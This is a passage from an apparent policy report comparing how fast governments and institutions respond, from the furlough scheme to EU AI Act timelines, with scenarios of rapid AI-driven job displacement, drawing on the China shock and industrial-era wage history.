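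Both governments were fast because they already had the records they needed. Britain paid through employers' payrolls, and the American tax agency first paid people whose bank details it had from earlier refunds. An estimated 6 million Americans earned too little to be required to file tax returns, and some of them had to register before they could get anything. Brookings' *Did CARES Act benefits reach vulnerable Americans* describes long delays and confusion for many households. A graduate who can't find a first job because AI workers do the junior work would be similarly hard to reach, since they aren't on any payroll and unemployment insurance usually requires a record of past work.

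Moving quickly also led to errors and gaps in coverage. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that almost 1.1 million American payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, had gone to dead people by the end of April 2020. That is less than 1 per cent of the 160.4 million payments in its report, which seems a tolerable error rate in an emergency. Britain's National Audit Office warned that fraud in the furlough scheme could be considerable, and that many people had lost earnings without qualifying for help.

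The furlough scheme is a good precedent for paying people quickly, but it was designed to keep jobs open until customers came back. A bookkeeper replaced by an AI worker has no job to go back to, so the payments would have to continue until they found different work or retired.

### Two decades after the China shock

The best-studied case of people having to find different work began when Chinese exports to the United States surged after 2000. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) attributes the loss of 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to this competition. That was between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the roughly 130 million jobs in the United States at the time. The losses were mainly in places that made goods such as furniture, textiles and home electronics.

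The surge in Chinese imports levelled off around 2010, so researchers could follow its effects for almost another decade. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that competition from China was still holding down employment rates and incomes in the most exposed areas in 2019. An economic model discussed in the paper had implied that workers would largely finish moving between industries and regions by 2013.

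The 2025 study tracks individual workers as well as places. By 2013, shops, clinics, schools and restaurants had added enough jobs to replace those lost in factories, though the population grew faster than employment. Most of the new jobs paid less, and different people took them. Many of these people had been children when the shock began, and immigrants, women and graduates were overrepresented. Most of the original factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with slower pay growth, while others stopped working. The original workers also became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere.

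Exposed areas lost foreign-born residents in the earlier study, but in the later one they attracted many foreign-born workers after 2010. In both, the original workers adjusted poorly, which matters more for this report.

Fifty-six per cent of the decline in manufacturing employment came from fewer young people starting work in the industry. Payroll data show that employers are also hiring fewer beginners in occupations exposed to AI. Manufacturing's experience suggests that such a decline in hiring can continue for 20 years without mass dismissals.

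The United States already had a retraining programme for these workers. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for people who lose their jobs to imports, but Autor and colleagues call it "far too small" to have reached most of those affected. Programmes for poor households hardly responded, and most of the extra public money that went to exposed areas came through Social Security and Medicare, which people generally receive after they retire or become too disabled to work.

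The programme's link to imports is another weakness, because losing a job does the same damage whatever the cause. It would be even harder to decide who qualified for a similar programme for AI, because companies' statements about AI's part in job cuts are unreliable and nobody can prove that AI took a job that an employer never advertised.

Some shocks fade faster, such as the 2007–2009 recession. By 2016, its effect on employment in the worst-hit areas had shrunk by more than two thirds, probably because much of the lost demand returned. In coal-mining areas, where demand did not return, employment rates were still low more than 25 years after the decline began in 1980. If AI workers permanently take over a kind of work, the declines caused by coal and Chinese imports are better comparisons than the recession.

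Areas exposed to Chinese competition that had above-average numbers of graduates gained other jobs over time, and some residents left to work elsewhere. In exposed areas with few graduates, total employment fell by more than manufacturing employment, and few people left. Since many of the jobs most exposed to AI require a degree, the people in them may adapt better than furniture workers did. But a furniture worker could in principle move to Houston and find work in an industry that didn't face Chinese competition. If one general model took over accounting, translation and legal drafting within a few years, moving to another city or another office job would help much less.

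### Wages in early industrial Britain

The delay in Britain was even longer. *Engels’ pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while average real wages (what wages could buy) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. The first period was longer than most working lives, so a weaver could have spent a whole career without seeing much of the gain.

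Some workers did much better or worse than the average. Factories competed with people who made goods by hand at home, so some workers gained while others lost (Allen 2021, *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*). Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. They add that the economist David Ricardo first thought machinery would help workers and then changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles.

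Allen argues that the new machines increased the demand for capital and so raised profits. Owners reinvested those profits, but took until the mid-nineteenth century to build up as much capital as the new technology required. After that, wages rose along with output. If AI followed the same course, the pause might be much shorter, since companies can install chips faster than Victorian owners could build mills and railways. But Victorian machines needed people to run them, which is why more capital eventually raised wages. AI workers that could do nearly all cognitive work would not create that demand for human workers, so wages might never catch up in the same way.

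Other economic historians dispute this account. Gregory Clark argues that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's figures show. In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), Crafts agrees with Allen that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output per worker, but finds that their share of national income changed little. On his figures, pay kept up with productivity when adjusted for the prices of what workers produced, but not for the prices of what they bought. It is therefore uncertain how much of the gain went to factory owners.

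Laws were also slow to follow industrialization. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill in 1771, but Parliament did not appoint the first factory inspectors until 1833, and Britain had no national unemployment insurance until 1911. Carvalho argues that rich countries built their welfare states to prevent socialist revolution. He worries that if owners no longer needed workers or soldiers, they would have little reason to support such reforms again. He presents this as an extreme outcome, but any estimate of how fast governments will respond assumes that they will still want to.

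### Schools, taxes and courts

For other institutions, the public record shows the time between a government's first formal step and the date a change took effect. It doesn't include the years before anyone decided to act.

England replaced its school course in information technology with a new computing curriculum. The government announced the change in January 2012, and schools began teaching the new curriculum in September 2014. That is fast, but a child who started school at five that year will not turn 18 until 2027.

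Taxes on wages are easier to collect than taxes on profits, because employers deduct them from pay, while companies can shift profits to countries with low rates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a plan to stop this in July 2013. In October 2021, 136 countries agreed on a minimum tax rate for large companies, and the first of them applied it in January 2024. A country that wanted to replace lost wage taxes with taxes on AI companies' profits would face the same problem, particularly if those companies were abroad.

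Liability law determines who pays when an AI worker makes a costly mistake. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a new product liability directive that covers software, and it is due to apply from December 2026. Labour law often applies quickly but may not cover the way jobs are lost. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but a firm that stops hiring and uses AI to replace staff as they leave doesn't have to notify anyone.

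Competition cases are slow because each side can contest the evidence. In October 2020, the American government sued Google over its dominance in search, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025. If an AI developer's lead grew because its model learned from customers, the developer could get much further ahead during a five-year case.

### A worked comparison

Suppose AI takes over 1 per cent of today's jobs in the first year, 2 per cent in the second, 4 per cent in the third and so on, doubling every year. The second column below gives the running total, and the third gives the running total if the yearly number takes three years to double.

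| End of year | Jobs taken over so far, doubling every year | Jobs taken over so far, doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3% | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 4% |
| 4 | 15% | 6% |
| 5 | 31% | 8% |

Suppose a law takes four years to design and apply. If legislators start work at the end of the first year, AI has replaced workers in 31 per cent of jobs by the time the law takes effect in the fast case, and in 8 per cent in the slow case. If they wait until 7 per cent of jobs have been lost, AI has replaced workers in every job before the law takes effect in the fast case. In the slow case, it has replaced them in a little under a quarter of jobs by the time the law takes effect.

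The same calculation can use the response times of real institutions. Each response below starts at the end of the first year, and losses are spread evenly over each year.

| Response | Time it took | Jobs taken over by then, fast case | Jobs taken over by then, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| British furlough scheme | 1 month | 1% | 1% |
| English computing curriculum | 2 years 8 months | 12% | 5% |
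| EU product liability law | 4 years 2 months | 37% | 9% |
| Google search case | 4 years 10 months | 59% | 11% |
| International minimum tax | 10 years 5 months | 100% | 51% |

In the fast case, only emergency income support arrives while the losses are still small. In the slow case, most of these institutions could act in time if they started promptly, but the international tax would still be very late.

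The starting figure of 1 per cent is about as large as the whole effect of the China shock on American jobs over seven years. The fast case produces roughly one China shock in the first year and sixteen in the fifth. Job losses spread across the country might do less damage per job than losses concentrated in factory towns, where closures also took customers away from local shops, but spread-out losses would leave workers fewer places with healthy job markets to move to.

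The calculation exaggerates in some ways. People who lose jobs may find new ones, and the jobs that are hardest to automate would probably disappear more slowly than the others. Payroll records also don't show annual doubling so far, since the gap in young people's employment is widening no faster than before. But hardware would not rule out the fast case. Epoch AI projects that computing capacity will grow 3.4-fold a year, which would be enough for the number of AI workers to double annually.

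### Rules on AI and their dates

Laws written specifically for AI have moved slowly too. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Its duties for "high-risk" uses, which include software that selects or manages workers, were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. The EU postponed the rules much faster than it made them, less than nine months after the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025.

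In the United States, audit requirements in Illinois begin in 2028. Nationally, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Companies can act on a voluntary accord immediately instead of waiting four years for a law, but they can also stop whenever it becomes expensive.

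These measures are mostly about how safely companies build and use AI. An auditor might find that a model is unreliable at processing insurance claims. But if the model is reliable, the audit does nothing for the clerks the model replaces, and could even speed up their replacement by reassuring employers.

### Responding faster

Governments can save time by making decisions in advance. An automatic stabiliser is a tax or benefit that changes with the economy without a new vote. For example, total unemployment payments rise in a recession. A legislature could decide now that benefits will last longer once employment falls by a certain amount. In the fast case, a rule triggered by a 3 per cent fall would take effect at the end of the second year. If legislators only started work on a law then, and it took four years to take effect, AI would already have taken 63 per cent of jobs.

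The share of each age group in work would be a better trigger for support than the unemployment rate. After the China shock, many people left the workforce and so no longer counted as unemployed, and the first losses from AI may fall on people who have never had a job. Gordon Hanson, speaking about the 2021 study by Autor and colleagues, suggested raising unemployment insurance or tax credits for low earners in areas hit by a shock, along with training suited to each region. For AI, a government might have to define the affected group by occupation as well as by place.

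Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay. If it covered half, an accountant who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive $10,000 a year for a limited time. Ordinary unemployment insurance stops when a person takes a job, so it can discourage people from accepting lower pay. Wage insurance might have helped the many factory workers who stayed where they were, but only if other jobs were available. If a third of all workers were looking for new jobs at once, pay in the remaining occupations could fall sharply, and the insurance would become very expensive just as revenue from wage taxes was falling.

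That tax problem could grow quickly. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of a country's income and profits 40 per cent. The country taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 15 per cent, so it collects 24 per cent of national income. If AI takes over 31 per cent of paid work and the wages for it become profits, the country collects only 21 per cent. Total output would have to grow by 13 per cent to raise as much money as before. A 24 per cent tax on both wages and profits would have collected 24 per cent of national income before and after the shift. But investors might build less if their taxes rose, and some of the new profits could end up in another country.

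AI companies tend to propose training as the remedy. In *AI at Work* (2025), OpenAI recommends grants, tax incentives and local training centres, and promises to help 10 million Americans improve their AI skills by 2030. In the fast case, AI would take over roughly 50 million American jobs in five years. A certificate in using AI should help people whose employers still need someone to direct it, but would do little for a clerk whose work AI does unsupervised. OpenAI also gains customers when more people learn to use its products.

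Governments could use AI workers themselves to process claims, check payments against death records and compare thousands of responses to a consultation. In the fast case, if AI cut the time needed to bring a law into force from four years to three, the law would take effect when 15 per cent of jobs had gone instead of 31 per cent. Elections, parliamentary votes and court hearings would be much harder to shorten, because people need time to object and to reach a compromise. An agency that used AI to refuse claims quickly would also need enough officials to hear appeals.

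Nobody knows which of these systems would fail first. *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes stress tests like those regulators use to see whether banks could survive a crisis. The EU would examine benefits, schools and taxes on the assumption that half of knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years, instead of the 20 to 25 years that the paper says people commonly assume. Such a test could show fairly cheaply, for example, that an unemployment office can register 5,000 people a week but not 50,000.

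### Slowing deployment

The other way to close the gap is to give institutions more time. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI reported that month that OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed the industry needed to pace itself and had promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

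AI companies can slow the development of new models much faster than governments can legislate. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks because of safety concerns. But during a pause, employers could keep replacing people with existing models. Chip factories would also keep running. If the number of chips grew 3.4-fold a year, a one-year pause would leave more than three times as many chips ready for the first model able to do whole jobs.

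In the worked comparison, a one-year pause in replacement would reduce the share of jobs taken over by the end of the fifth year from 31 to 15 per cent. Lengthening the doubling time from one year to three would reduce it to 8 per cent. Lasting limits on how fast AI spreads would therefore help more than a single pause, but they would be harder to maintain because companies would have more to gain by breaking them.

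In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that AI researchers should treat lost livelihoods as a safety problem. One of the risks they list is automation that outpaces society's ability to adapt. They call for support for displaced workers and payment for people whose work developers use as training data. These payments could slow deployment slightly by raising its cost, but they would go to writers and artists, not to most displaced clerks.

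Opponents of a slowdown have serious arguments. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Delay also hurts people, such as patients waiting for better treatment or those who can't afford a lawyer. A country that slows down alone may lose business to others without saving many jobs, much as England failed to keep its textile machinery at home. If the leading companies agree on a common pace, they may also protect themselves from competitors and keep prices high. Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool for spreading the benefits of AI, so a government that approved such an agreement would need a way to stop the companies from using it to divide the market.

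### Rules for the wrong technology

Critics of early regulation argue that nobody can write good rules for a technology that may soon work differently. Patel thinks locking in AI safety rules now would be a mistake because we don't know what AI will look like even a year from now. He points out that nearly all current methods for making AI behave well are meant for models whose weights stay fixed after release. A law requiring those methods could force companies to keep using them after models start learning on the job.

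The AI Act gives this argument some support. The Commission drafted it before ChatGPT existed, when most discussion was about systems built for one purpose. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. If the act had passed two years earlier, they would have had to reopen it to add those rules.

The argument is strongest against detailed technical requirements and much weaker against unemployment insurance, wage insurance or a broader tax base, which do not depend on how a model learns. The Centre for Future Generations adds that better social protection would be useful even if AI affected jobs only mildly. That is largely true of benefits that people claim only after they lose income, since few would claim them if few jobs disappeared. It is less true of strict limits on dismissing staff, which could make employers more reluctant to hire the young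 people who already seem to be losing opportunities.
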